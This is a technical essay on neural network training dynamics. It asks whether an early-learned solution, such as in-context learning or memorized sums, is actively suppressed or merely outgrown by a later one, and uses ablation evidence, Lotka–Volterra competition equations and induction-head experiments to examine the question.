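# Why a fast-learned neural network solution must be suppressed rather than merely outgrown

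## What it means for an early solution to be suppressed

A neural network can learn two ways of doing the same task in one training run, one quickly and the other slowly. For example, a network that learns to label handwritten characters may first copy the label from a matching example in its input, and only much later store the labels in its weights. In several experiments, the early ability then faded even though it still gave correct answers on the training data. Networks that learn arithmetic can change in a similar way. They first memorize the sums in the training set, then learn a general method, and end with little trace of the memorized sums.

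The second solution is better in some respect but takes longer to learn. This difference in speed explains why the first solution appears earlier, but not why it later disappears. Let u be the strength of the first solution and v the strength of the second. If the two do not interact, the loss that training minimizes splits into separate parts, L(u, v) = A(u) + B(v). Training changes u according to the slope of A, which does not depend on v. Once u has settled at the value that minimizes A, it stays there no matter when v grows, and the network ends up with both solutions.

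If the first solution shrinks while the data and training procedure stay the same, something must couple it to the second. Coupling here means any way the strength of one solution changes the gradient or loss of the other. "Fast" and "slow" refer only to the order in which the solutions are learned. Which one generalizes better varies by case.

### Circuits, logits and loss

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of components and the connections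 between them. The survey also explains that every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the network's final state is a sum with one term for each component.

From that final state the network computes a logit for every possible label, an unnormalized score z(y). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

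p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over all labels k.

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct label, averaged over the training examples, and it approaches zero as the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct labels. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step downhill. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope with respect to a logit is p(y) − 1 for the correct label and p(y) for every other label. This gap between prediction and target is the residual error, and every circuit's gradient depends on it. An example whose correct label already has probability 0.99 therefore changes the weights very little.

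Many training runs also use weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Under plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to a penalty on the squared norm of the parameters, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses that form. Cross-entropy pushes logits up, because a more confident right answer has a lower loss, while weight decay pushes them down.

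Two families of experiments supply most of the evidence. The first concerns in-context learning (ICL), where a model answers from examples in its input without changing its weights, and in-weights learning (IWL), where it answers from associations stored in its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences that either method could solve. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as a ninth that the model had to label. Every class kept the same label throughout training. ICL appeared first and later gave way to IWL. Such an appearance and later loss within one run is called transience. The usual circuit for ICL is the induction head, a pair of attention heads in successive layers. The first head attaches to each item a record of the item before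 it. The second uses those records to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current item, and copies it.

The second family concerns grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training set. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of all possible pairs. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%. The fast solution is memorization and the slow one is a general algorithm for addition. Singh and colleagues call transience "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, because their networks went from the more general solution to the less general one.

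### Suppressed or outgrown

Because components add their outputs, the logit for a label is approximately a sum, z(y) = f(y) + s(y), where f is the fast solution's contribution and s is the slow solution's. The fast solution is suppressed if f shrinks in absolute value, and outgrown if f stays the same while s grows.

The two solutions favour the same labels on the training data, so the training loss is low in either case and doesn't show what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs where they disagree. Suppose such an input has two possible labels, the fast solution gives the right label a logit of 3, the slow solution gives the wrong label a logit of 5, and neither adds anything else. Softmax then gives the right label a probability of 0.12, so the network answers wrongly even though the fast solution is fully intact. The table compares this case with an earlier moment in training and with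 two versions of suppression.

| State of the network | Fast solution's logit for the right label | Slow solution's logit for the wrong label | Probability of the right label | Same, with the slow solution silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Fast solution outgrown | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Fast solution partly suppressed | 0.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Fast solution fully suppressed | 0 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

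Accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, so the last three rows all count as the same error. In each case, accuracy on inputs like this one would rise and then collapse.

Published descriptions often don't distinguish between a solution being suppressed and being outgrown. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a paper on how transformers classify from examples in their input, notes that researchers usually observe transience through accuracy on inputs that require ICL, and takes the drop after the peak as a sign that the ICL mechanism is fading from the model. The drop alone does not establish this, though it may well be true of those networks. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) says that a slowly learned algorithm "comes to dominate" one that generalizes better, which could describe either case. The same paper finds neurons that encode memorized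 statistics in the later phase of training but not in the earlier one. This is good evidence that the network learned the slow solution, but it doesn't show what happened to the fast one.

An early solution can be outgrown without anything acting against it, because the slower solution's growth is enough to change their sum. The early solution's ability remains in the network, and removing the later circuit would recover it. Only a fall in the early solution's own contribution, f, needs an explanation beyond the difference in learning speed.

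### Measuring the fast solution by itself

The most direct test of suppression is to ablate the slow circuit, which means setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and see how the network's predictions change. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean example. In the small two-layer transformer they trained, the fast solution is a memorized association between pairs of tokens, and the slow solution is an induction head. The association can be expressed as one coefficient in the weights and the induction head as three more. On inputs meant to test the memorized pairs, the trained network scored 0.22. When they deleted everything except the association's coefficient, it scored 0.99. When they kept the three induction coefficients as well, it scored 0.14. The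 association has the same strength in both reduced networks, so the induction head's output accounts for the whole difference between them. The full network's accuracy alone would suggest that the association had been largely lost, even though it is still in the weights.

Even perfect accuracy after ablation can hide the loss of most of the fast solution's contribution. In the third row of the table, the fast solution has shrunk from 3 to 0.5 but still puts the right label on top once the competing solution is removed. The logits or the loss would show the change in size. Musat and colleagues also followed the coefficients through training, and they describe the association as levelling off well before the induction head had developed much. This is stronger evidence than accuracy after ablation that the association was outgrown.

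Nanda and colleagues built a loss-based version of the test for modular addition. The general algorithm represents numbers as waves at a few key frequencies, so they could split the network's logits into a part at those frequencies and a remainder. Restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, tracks the general algorithm. Excluded loss, which removes them and is measured on the training data, tracks memorization. Between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose while training loss and test loss stayed flat, so the memorized part of the output was fitting the training set increasingly badly with no change in overall performance. Judging the fast solution by accuracy would therefore mislead in the opposite direction from the previous example, where accuracy was poor although the fast solution was intact. The split is imperfect because memorization probably spreads over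 all frequencies, so the exclusion removes a little of it too.

Other researchers have applied the method to new tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses the two losses to study networks that learn group composition, a generalization of modular addition. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a task whose correct rule is a checkerboard pattern over a 48 × 48 grid of inputs. Because the pattern is known in advance, researchers can isolate the part of the output that follows the rule without first finding the circuit that computes it.

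A second approach is to track the fast circuit's internal workings across checkpoints. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Besides comparing the network's predictions with those of ideal strategies, they measured how strongly the second attention layer favors symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, the pattern characteristic of an induction head. When the set of chains is of intermediate size, the network first generalizes to new chains and eventually switches to memorizing the training set. The measure is high in the generalizing phase and low in the memorizing phase. An outgrown circuit would keep its attention pattern, so this drop points to suppression.

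Some internal measurements are unreliable evidence of suppression. The total norm of the weights can fall without showing which circuit shrank. Probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activations, can show that information is present, but the network may not use it, as Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. Weights can also mislead, because most transformers rescale the residual stream by its overall size, a step called layer normalization. If the slow solution's output grows, the rescaling can shrink the fast solution's share of the logits while the fast solution's weights stay the same. This counts as suppression by the definition above, since the contribution to the output falls, but it is shallow because silencing the slow circuit would undo it.

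The third approach tests the network, without changing it, on inputs where the slow circuit doesn't help. To test ICL, Singh and colleagues gave familiar characters the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, and compared the network's scores for only those two labels. A large logit for the label stored in the weights therefore cannot determine the answer, and chance is 50%. A fall to chance on this test is much better evidence of suppression than a fall in ordinary accuracy, although stray logits from the slow solution could still hide a weak ICL signal.

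Such inputs are easy to confuse with ones that the slow circuit merely cannot answer. In Musat and colleagues' experiment, the test of memorized pairs left the relevant pair out of the context, so the induction head had nothing correct to copy. But the head's attention weights always sum to one, so it still attends to something and adds its output. Another kind of test deliberately makes the two solutions disagree. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of inputs that swaps the labels of two familiar characters, so that copying from the context gives one answer and the stored association gives the other. The score tracks which strategy prevails at each point in training, so it can change when either strategy gets stronger or weaker.

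### What the two solutions might share

When such measurements show that the fast solution weakens, five main mechanisms could couple it to the slow one. The first is the shared output. Both circuits add to the same logits, so as their sum nears the target, the residual error that strengthens either of them shrinks. The second is softmax normalization, because probabilities must sum to one and raising one label's probability lowers the total for the rest. The third is weight norm. Weight decay penalizes every circuit, and circuits differ in what Varma and colleagues call efficiency, the size of the logit they produce for a given parameter norm. The fourth is competition for attention heads, because a head has only one attention pattern on a given input and two strategies may need it to attend to different places. The fifth is capacity, the limited number of dimensions in which a network can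 represent anything. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that more of the competing representations in a modular-addition network survived when they gave it more dimensions.

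## A two-equation model of competing solutions

Two of these couplings, the shared output and weight decay, fit into a pair of equations ecologists use to model species competing for the same food. The equations show when the fast solution shrinks and when it merely stops growing. Softmax requires a different loss function, so it is discussed later.

### Competition between species

A small population with plenty of food grows in proportion to its size. Growth slows as the population approaches its carrying capacity, the largest size the environment can support. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations add a second population that uses some of the same resources. In the form that *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* uses, with the letters changed, they are:

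dN1/dt = g1·N1·(1 − (N1 + α12·N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = g2·N2·(1 − (N2 + α21·N1)/K2)

N1 and N2 are the population sizes, K1 and K2 the carrying capacities, and g1 and g2 the growth rates when both populations are very small. The competition coefficient α12 measures how much an additional individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, relative to an additional individual of species 1.

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) derives such coefficients from a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur. In the model, each resource regrows by itself, and each species consumes the resources at fixed rates and needs a certain intake to maintain itself. The competition between two species is then a weighted sum, over all resources, of the product of their consumption rates. Two species therefore compete strongly if they have the same diet and not at all if they have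 no food in common.

Ecologists often predict the outcome from the invasion growth rate, which *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* defines as the average growth rate per individual of a rare species while the rest of the community is at a steady state. Two species coexist if each can grow when it is rare and the other is established. If only one can, it normally drives the other to zero, which is called competitive exclusion.

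### Deriving the equations for a network

The derivation below is original, although parts of it closely resemble published work. Suppose the network's output on an input x is u·f1(x) + v·f2(x), where the fast solution computes f1 and the slow one computes f2. Both functions are fixed, and training changes only their strengths, u and v. Each function has a mean square of one over the training data, so u and v give the size of each contribution. The overlap r = E[f1·f2] is the functions' average product over the training data. It is 1 if they are identical there and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

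Let y(x) be the target and let the loss be half the mean squared error:

L = ½·E[(y − u·f1 − v·f2)²]

Gradient descent changes u in proportion to −∂L/∂u, which is the average of f1 times the residual error:

−∂L/∂u = E[f1·(y − u·f1 − v·f2)] = c1 − u − r·v

Here c1 = E[f1·y] is the fast solution's correlation with the target. The term −r·v couples the two solutions. To the extent that they overlap, the part of the target that the slow solution already predicts no longer strengthens the fast one.

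Most circuits pass through several layers, so their strength depends on a product of weights. The simplest case is u = a·b with a = b. By the chain rule, the gradient changes a at the rate b·(c1 − u − r·v), and weight decay subtracts λ1·a. Because a and b are equal, da/dt = a·(c1 − λ1 − u − r·v). And because u = a², du/dt = 2a·da/dt. The same steps for v give the pair:

du/dt = 2u·(Ku − u − r·v), with Ku = c1 − λ1

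dv/dt = 2v·(Kv − v − r·u), with Kv = c2 − λ2

These are the Lotka–Volterra equations. Each solution's carrying capacity, Ku or Kv, is its correlation with the target minus its decay rate. The growth rates at small size are 2Ku and 2Kv, and both competition coefficients equal the overlap r. The two decay rates may differ even when the whole network uses one weight-decay setting, because circuits differ in efficiency.

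This model closely parallels MacArthur's. The training examples correspond to the resources, the residual error on an example to the amount of that resource left, and the decay rate to the intake a species needs to maintain itself. One important difference is that a residual error can change sign, while a resource can't fall below zero. When the sign changes, an example that once strengthened a solution begins to weaken it.

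With only one solution, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u·(Ku − u). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for linear networks without decay, with the strength of an input-output correlation in place of Ku. Under this equation, u follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise, and a levelling off. They also found that a² − b² stays constant during training, so weights that start equal remain equal. With decay, any difference shrinks. In their solution, the correlations are orthogonal and do not interact, which corresponds to r = 0.

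*Machine Learning as Ecology* (Howell, Cui and colleagues, 2019) showed that Lotka–Volterra equations also describe the training of support vector machines, classifiers that place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Each data point is a species in that model, and similar points from the same class compete. In the network model, the species are whole solutions and the data points are their food.

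### When the fast solution survives

If both strengths settle above zero, both brackets must equal zero, which gives:

u* = (Ku − r·Kv)/(1 − r²)

v* = (Kv − r·Ku)/(1 − r²)

When r is between 0 and 1, both values are positive only if Ku/Kv is between r and 1/r. Cui and colleagues give the same condition for two species in MacArthur's model, with niche overlap in place of r. The fast solution dies out if the ratio is below that range, and the slow solution never becomes established if it is above.

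The table uses Ku = 0.8 and Kv = 1, so the slow solution is somewhat better. The two right-hand columns give each solution's growth rate when it is tiny and the other has settled.

| Overlap r | Final fast strength | Final slow strength | Growth rate of a tiny slow solution | Growth rate of a tiny fast solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
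| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.20 |

At r = 0, the fast solution reaches 0.8 and stays there while the slow one outgrows it. At r = 0.5, the fast solution again reaches 0.8 but then falls to 0.4 as the slow one grows. At r = 0.9, it falls to zero. Wherever both survive, the fast solution's strength drops by r times the final strength of the slow one. With squared loss, any positive overlap therefore produces some suppression.

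Two good solutions to the same task can't have a small overlap on its training data. Suppose the labels and both solutions' outputs are all +1 or −1. If the fast solution is right on 90% of the examples and the slow one on 95%, they disagree on at most 15%, so their overlap r is at least 0.7. The overlap can be near zero only if the two solutions predict different parts of the target. The bound doesn't limit how much the solutions disagree on inputs outside the training data.

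### Speed decides when, not who

In these equations, a solution with a larger K also grows faster from a tiny start. Saxe and colleagues similarly found that the time needed to learn a correlation is inversely proportional to its strength. If the better solution grows more slowly, something else must therefore be slowing it. It may start from a much smaller strength, or consist of several parts that have little effect until all of them have formed. Multiplying du/dt by a speed factor p and dv/dt by a smaller factor q roughly models this slowdown.

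Once the fast solution has settled at Ku, a tiny slow solution obeys approximately:

dv/dt = 2q·(Kv − r·Ku)·v

This is exponential growth, but the fast solution has reduced its rate from 2q·Kv. With r = 0.9, q = 1 and the K values above, the slow solution takes about 21 units of time to grow from one millionth to one tenth, compared with about 6 without the fast solution. Reducing q to 0.1 increases the 21 units to 206, but the fast solution still ends at zero.

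The speed factors can't change the outcome because both strengths move to lower the same function, whatever p and q are. Weight decay on a and b adds a penalty of ½·λ1·(a² + b²), which equals λ1·u when a = b. Training therefore lowers L + λ1·u + λ2·v. When r is below 1, this function is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point among non-negative values of u and v. Changing p or q changes only the route to that point. Cui and colleagues recount that MacArthur used such a function to show that his model has only one stable equilibrium.

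In *Non-negative Least Squares via Overparametrization* (2022), Chou, Maly and Verdun proved a general result for training without decay. It covers any number of strengths, each a product of two or more weights that start equal. Continuous gradient descent from any positive start reaches the best fit to the target that non-negative strengths can achieve. When only one such fit exists, starting values can't affect which solutions survive.

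The closest published work to this calculation concerns diagonal linear networks, in which every coefficient of a linear model is a product of two weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out how such a network learns without weight decay when its weights start near zero. In their two-feature example, the first coefficient rises to 0.2. When the second switches on, the first drops back to zero and later settles at −0.2. The drop to zero is the same kind of exclusion as at r = 0.9 above. The later change of sign is possible because the coefficient's two weights start unequal, whereas the product of two equal weights cannot be negative.

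Weight decay here produces a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Statisticians call this penalty the lasso, and it sets weak coefficients exactly to zero. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that even without an explicit penalty, a diagonal network passes through roughly the solutions that the lasso would give for smaller and smaller penalties as training time grows. The match is exact under a monotonicity condition and approximate otherwise. It is presumably approximate when a strength rises and later falls.

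### Shrinking without weight decay

Without decay, the carrying capacities equal the correlations with the target. Three cases show the effect of the shared error alone.

Suppose both solutions fit all the training data exactly, so that f1 = f2 = y there and r = 1. The equations become du/dt = 2u·(1 − u − v) and dv/dt = 2v·(1 − u − v). Both strengths stop changing when their sum reaches 1. Because they grow at the same proportional rate, the ratio u/v stays constant. If u starts at 0.01 and v at 0.0001, the fast solution ends with 99% of the output and the slow one with 1%. Unequal speed factors would change these shares, but neither solution would shrink. A slow solution that appears after the fast one has fitted the data has a growth rate of zero. However well it would generalize, it has no advantage on the training data, so something else must cause a takeover.

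Now suppose the slow solution is exactly right and the fast one errs on some training examples. Then f2 = y and c2 = 1, and the fast solution's correlation with the target equals its overlap with the slow solution, so c1 = r. This puts the pair exactly on the boundary of exclusion, because Ku = r·Kv. Once the slow solution has caught up, v stays close to 1 − r·u, and substituting this into the first equation gives:

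du/dt ≈ −2(1 − r²)·u²

The fast solution's strength u falls roughly as 1/t, or more precisely as u ≈ 1/(2(1 − r²)·t) at late times. It falls because the residual error changes sign. As the slow solution takes over, the remaining errors come increasingly from the fast solution's own mistakes, and correcting them weakens it. If the fast solution errs on 10% of examples with ±1 labels, r is 0.8. Starting from 0.8, its strength takes about 16 units of time to fall to a tenth of that value and about 170 to fall to a hundredth. With errors on only 1% of examples, even the first tenfold drop takes about 116 units.

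If both solutions also decay at the same rate λ, the fast solution's growth rate near zero becomes −2λ(1 − r), so its decline is eventually exponential. With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.01, that rate is −0.004, and the exponential decline overtakes the 1/t decline only after about 250 units of time.

In the third case r = 0, and neither solution affects the other. This requires the target to have two unrelated parts. If the slow solution alone matched the target exactly, an uncorrelated fast solution would also be uncorrelated with the target, and the network would not have learned the fast solution.

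### Cross-entropy and the logit budget

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error, and this matters because cross-entropy never reaches a point where a correct logit is too large. With two labels, cross-entropy is also called logistic loss. If both solutions are right on every example, the correct label leads the other by u + v and the loss is log(1 + exp(−(u + v))). Without decay, the equation for the fast solution becomes:

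du/dt = 2u·s, where s = 1/(1 + exp(u + v))

The factor s is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, so it can become very small but never negative. It falls from 0.5 at u + v = 0 to about 0.007 at u + v = 5, which weakens the gradient about 75-fold. The slow solution's gradient has the same factor, so each solution slows the other's growth but can't reverse it. The sum u + v keeps rising roughly as the logarithm of training time.

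The same holds for softmax over many labels. Let f1(k) be the fast solution's score for label k at unit strength, and p(k) the network's probability for that label. On each example the gradient moves u in proportion to:

f1(correct label) − Σ p(k)·f1(k)

The second term is a weighted average of the fast solution's scores. An average can't exceed the largest score, so the difference is never negative if the fast solution ranks the correct label highest. Under softmax, two circuits therefore compete only when they support different labels.

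*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this slowing effect gradient starvation, for cases in which frequent features leave little gradient for rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift in the data let a straight boundary separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, even after longer training. The paper defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. This explains why a network may never learn a second solution, but not why it would lose one that it had already learned and that was right on every example.

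In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reached the same conclusion with a model that adds a logit from in-context learning to one from memorization. Either solution can slow the other's growth by reducing the loss, but the in-context solution keeps growing if there is no penalty on its weight.

Weight decay turns the fast solution's slowdown into a decline. Its growth rate becomes 2(s − λ1), so it grows only while the remaining error s exceeds its decay rate λ1. The network therefore has a logit budget, a total logit above which the remaining error is too small to maintain the weights. If the fast solution's decay rate is 0.02, it settles at a logit of about 3.9. A slow solution with a decay rate of 0.01 can still grow there, and it raises the total to about 4.6. This reduces the error to 0.01, which is too small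 to maintain the fast solution, so the fast solution decays exponentially at a rate of 0.02. Its complete disappearance depends on the model's assumption that a circuit's norm is directly proportional to its logit.

Disagreement on training data can also make the fast solution shrink under cross-entropy, but much less than under squared error. Let the slow solution be right on every example and the fast one wrong on a fraction e of them, with no decay. While the slow solution is negligible, the fast one settles at ln((1 − e)/e), which is about 2.2 for e = 0.1. As v becomes large, the gradient on u approaches a multiple of:

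(1 − e)·exp(−u) − e·exp(u)

This equals zero at half the earlier value, about 1.1, so the fast solution drifts toward half its original logit rather than zero. Once the slow solution is strong enough to give the right answer on the examples that the fast one gets wrong, those examples have little loss left, so the pressure against the fast solution fades.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports an experiment that matches this setting well. Two-layer networks were trained with cross-entropy on strings of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of several entries, and a simpler product of other entries agreed with it on, say, 90% of the strings. The networks learned the simple feature early and the exact one later. Even after learning the exact feature sufficiently well, they kept the simple one, and its last-layer weights remained stable, especially when the two features agreed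 often. The networks had formed largely separate groups of neurons for the two features, so a shared component is unlikely to explain the result. This is strong evidence that a few errors on the training data are not enough to remove an early solution.

The learning times Qiu and colleagues measured also resemble the model's. The time needed to learn the exact feature changed little as agreement between the features increased, then rose sharply beyond a threshold. In the squared-loss equations, a fast solution that has settled first multiplies the slow one's growth time by 1/(1 − r²). That factor is about 1.3 when the features agree on 75% of examples, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. Qiu and colleagues trained with a different loss, so only the shape of the relationship is comparable. Even at 99% agreement, their networks eventually fitted the exact feature perfectly.

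### A strength held in a single weight

The Lotka–Volterra form depends on building each strength from a product. If u and v are single weights, the factors 2u and 2v disappear. With squared loss and no decay, the equations are linear:

du/dt = c1 − u − r·v

dv/dt = c2 − v − r·u

In the linear model, a solution with tiny strength grows at full speed from the start instead of waiting on a plateau. Strengths can also become negative. With c1 = 0.8, c2 = 1 and r = 0.9, the fast solution ends at about −0.53, while the slow one rises to 1.47. The network uses the fast solution with its sign reversed to correct the slow one. If the fast solution errs on some examples and the slow one is exactly right, the fast one still goes to zero, but exponentially instead of as 1/t. Which model suits a trained network is an empirical question. Ding and colleagues tried both on modular addition and preferred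 the linear one.

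## A memorized association that slows in-context learning

In the two-layer transformer of Musat and colleagues, the fast solution, a memorized association, needs one coefficient, while the slow solution, an induction head, needs three. The network is wide enough for both, and they share no attention head. The researchers trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent and mention no weight decay. The two solutions are therefore coupled only through their shared output, so the effect of that coupling can be seen in isolation.

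### Four directions in weight space

Each training sequence contains four pairs of tokens followed by a query, which is the first token of one of those pairs. The network must predict that pair's second token. In the sequence "ab gh cd ef g", for example, the answer is h. Sixteen of the 80 tokens are common and have fixed partners, which the network can memorize. The other 64 are rare, and the researchers keep replacing the vectors that represent them, so the network can find a rare token's partner only by looking in the sequence.

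The network has one attention head per layer, no multi-layer perceptrons, and about 50,000 trainable weights. The symmetry of the data limits how these weights can change. Swapping two common pairs leaves the distribution of sequences the same, so the average gradient can't favor a particular pair. Using this and a similar symmetry of positions, Musat and colleagues prove that weights that start in a certain 28-dimensional space stay there. In experiments, weights that start elsewhere move toward this space. Only four of the 28 coefficients grow appreciably during training.

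| Coefficient | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| α | First attention head | Attaches to each token a record of the token before it |
| β | Second attention head | Finds the token whose record matches the query |
| γ | Output layer | Raises the logit of the token that the second head found |
| δ | Output layer | Raises the logit of the query's memorized partner |

α, β and γ make up the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the weight matrices of such a head have a simple, interpretable structure.

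The trained network is right 77% of the time on sequences made entirely of rare tokens. It still scores 75% with only α, β and γ left in place, but 5% or less with any two of them. Each of the three is nearly useless until the other two have grown, which explains the slow start. The association works without any other component, so the error drives δ at full strength from the first step, as with the single-weight strengths in the previous section.

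Musat and colleagues also trained a restricted version of the network, keeping only these four coefficients after each step. Its learning curves closely matched those of the full network, so the four coefficients are enough to reproduce the competition.

### How the association reduces the gradient

Let fr be the probability that the query is a rare token. Let fv be the probability that a common query has an unusual partner in the sequence, which is then the right answer. Musat and colleagues prove that once the association has a large logit, the gradient on the induction head falls to about this fraction of its value without the association:

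fr + (1 − fr)·fv

The proof considers three kinds of query:

- **Rare query.** The association adds nothing to the logits, so the gradient is unchanged.
- **Common query with its usual partner.** The association already gives the right answer nearly all the probability. The residual error almost vanishes, and the gradient with it.
- **Common query with an unusual partner.** The association raises the logit of a wrong answer. In a large vocabulary, the right answer had a probability near zero anyway, so its error was already close to the maximum of 1 and can hardly increase. The gradient stays about the same.

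With fr = 0.1 and fv = 0.05, the fraction is 0.145, about a sevenfold reduction. Multiplying all three gradients by the same constant makes the coefficients follow the same path more slowly, so the early growth of the induction head would take about seven times as long. If every query were a common token with its usual partner, the fraction would be zero, and the training data would provide no gradient toward learning an induction head.

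The formula assumes that the association's logit grows without limit, which doesn't happen if some pairings are unusual. Training stops increasing the logit when the association's predicted probability matches its accuracy, 1 − fv. An error of fv then remains on the usual pairings and adds (1 − fr)(1 − fv)·fv to the fraction. In the example, this raises the fraction from 0.145 to 0.188, so the reduction is closer to fivefold.

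The reduction is smaller when there are only two labels. Qiu and colleagues show that a simple feature that agrees with the label on a fraction λ of examples leaves 4λ(1 − λ) of the exact feature's gradient, which is 0.19 for λ = 0.95. With no rare tokens and 5% unusual pairings, the corrected formula above gives about 0.10. The fast solution leaves almost the same error in both settings, but a two-label network starts with an error of 0.5 instead of nearly 1.

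Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence has the opposite effect. If it appears b times among a much larger number of other pairs, the gradient on the induction head is about b times as large, because each copy contributes the same signal while the signals from unrelated pairs average to zero. The two effects multiply, so seven copies in a very long sequence would roughly cancel a sevenfold reduction.

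The training run that Musat and colleagues describe in detail is a weak test of the delay. They made 90% of the tokens rare, so by the formula, the association could have reduced the induction head's gradient by at most a tenth. The run shows the order in which the two solutions form, but the argument for a long delay depends on the theorem.

### Does the association weaken?

Musat and colleagues describe the association as levelling off early and report no later decline. Their theorem covers only the induction head's gradient, but the gradient on δ is easy to derive. Let p be the probability the network assigns to a common query's usual partner. Training pushes δ up in proportion to 1 − p if that partner is the right answer, and down in proportion to p if it isn't. Rare queries have no effect on δ.

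The training details suggest that common tokens always kept their usual partners in this run. If so, every training update on δ was upward. The induction head could make these updates smaller by answering the same queries, but it couldn't reverse their direction, so without weight decay the association could only be outgrown.

With unusual pairings, the shared output alone would partly suppress the association. Once the induction head is strong, the calculation is the same as for any fast solution that makes some errors under cross-entropy, and δ's logit drifts toward half its earlier value. With 80 tokens and fv = 0.05, it would fall from about 7.3 to about 3.7 and then stop.

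It is less clear how strong the association was at the end of the run. Used alone, it gives the right partner 99% of the time, but even a tiny logit can do that when nothing else contributes to the output. The loss is a better measure of its strength. Guessing uniformly among 80 tokens gives a loss of 4.38, and the association alone gives 4.34. If a tenth of the queries were common, a confident association would have lowered the loss to about 3.9, and a loss of 4.34 would correspond to a logit of only about 0.4. So either the association was still weak, or far fewer than a tenth of the queries were common. If it was weak, its accuracy was probably what levelled off early, and its logit never grew as large as the theorem assumes.

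### Starvation favors the early solution

The delay is only partly the gradient starvation described earlier, because rare tokens always leave some error that only the induction head can reduce. In the two-class example from *Gradient Starvation*, by contrast, the dominant feature leaves almost no error. Weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a different optimizer all failed to make that network use the neglected coordinate.

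The paper also proves a general result for a linear approximation to very wide networks, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. If two features are coupled, the stronger one reduces how much the network learns of the weaker one. In the terms used here, the fast solution holds back the slow one, and weight decay does not necessarily prevent this.

Spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared logits, did work. This discourages large logits, so the dominant feature can't reduce the error to almost nothing, and the remaining error can drive learning of the neglected feature. In the two-class example, the response to the dominant feature fell and the response to the other rose. The change in the training objective shrank the fast solution, which allowed the slow one to grow, whereas in ordinary transience the slow solution grows first.

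Taken alone, starvation predicts that the first solution will stay and that the second will arrive late or never.

### Early solutions that remain in use

Several experiments on other networks agree with that prediction. Qiu and colleagues' networks kept the simple feature when it often agreed with the exact one, even with regularization. When the two agreed on only about 60% of examples, the weights devoted to the simple feature shrank, and a retrained last layer recovered it less well. Qiu and colleagues write that the simple feature's ideal strength would reach zero if the exact feature's logit grew without limit. Minimizing their loss formula instead gives half the original logit, which is 1.1 at 90% agreement but only 0.2 at 60%. The pressure to keep the simple feature is therefore much weaker at 60%, although this alone doesn't explain why its internal weights shrank.

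In language models, a later solution may even depend on an earlier one. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied BERT, an early transformer language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The model soon did well on ordinary examples, apparently by checking whether the sentences shared words. It improved only later on pairs built to defeat this heuristic, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which share all their words although the first does not imply the second.

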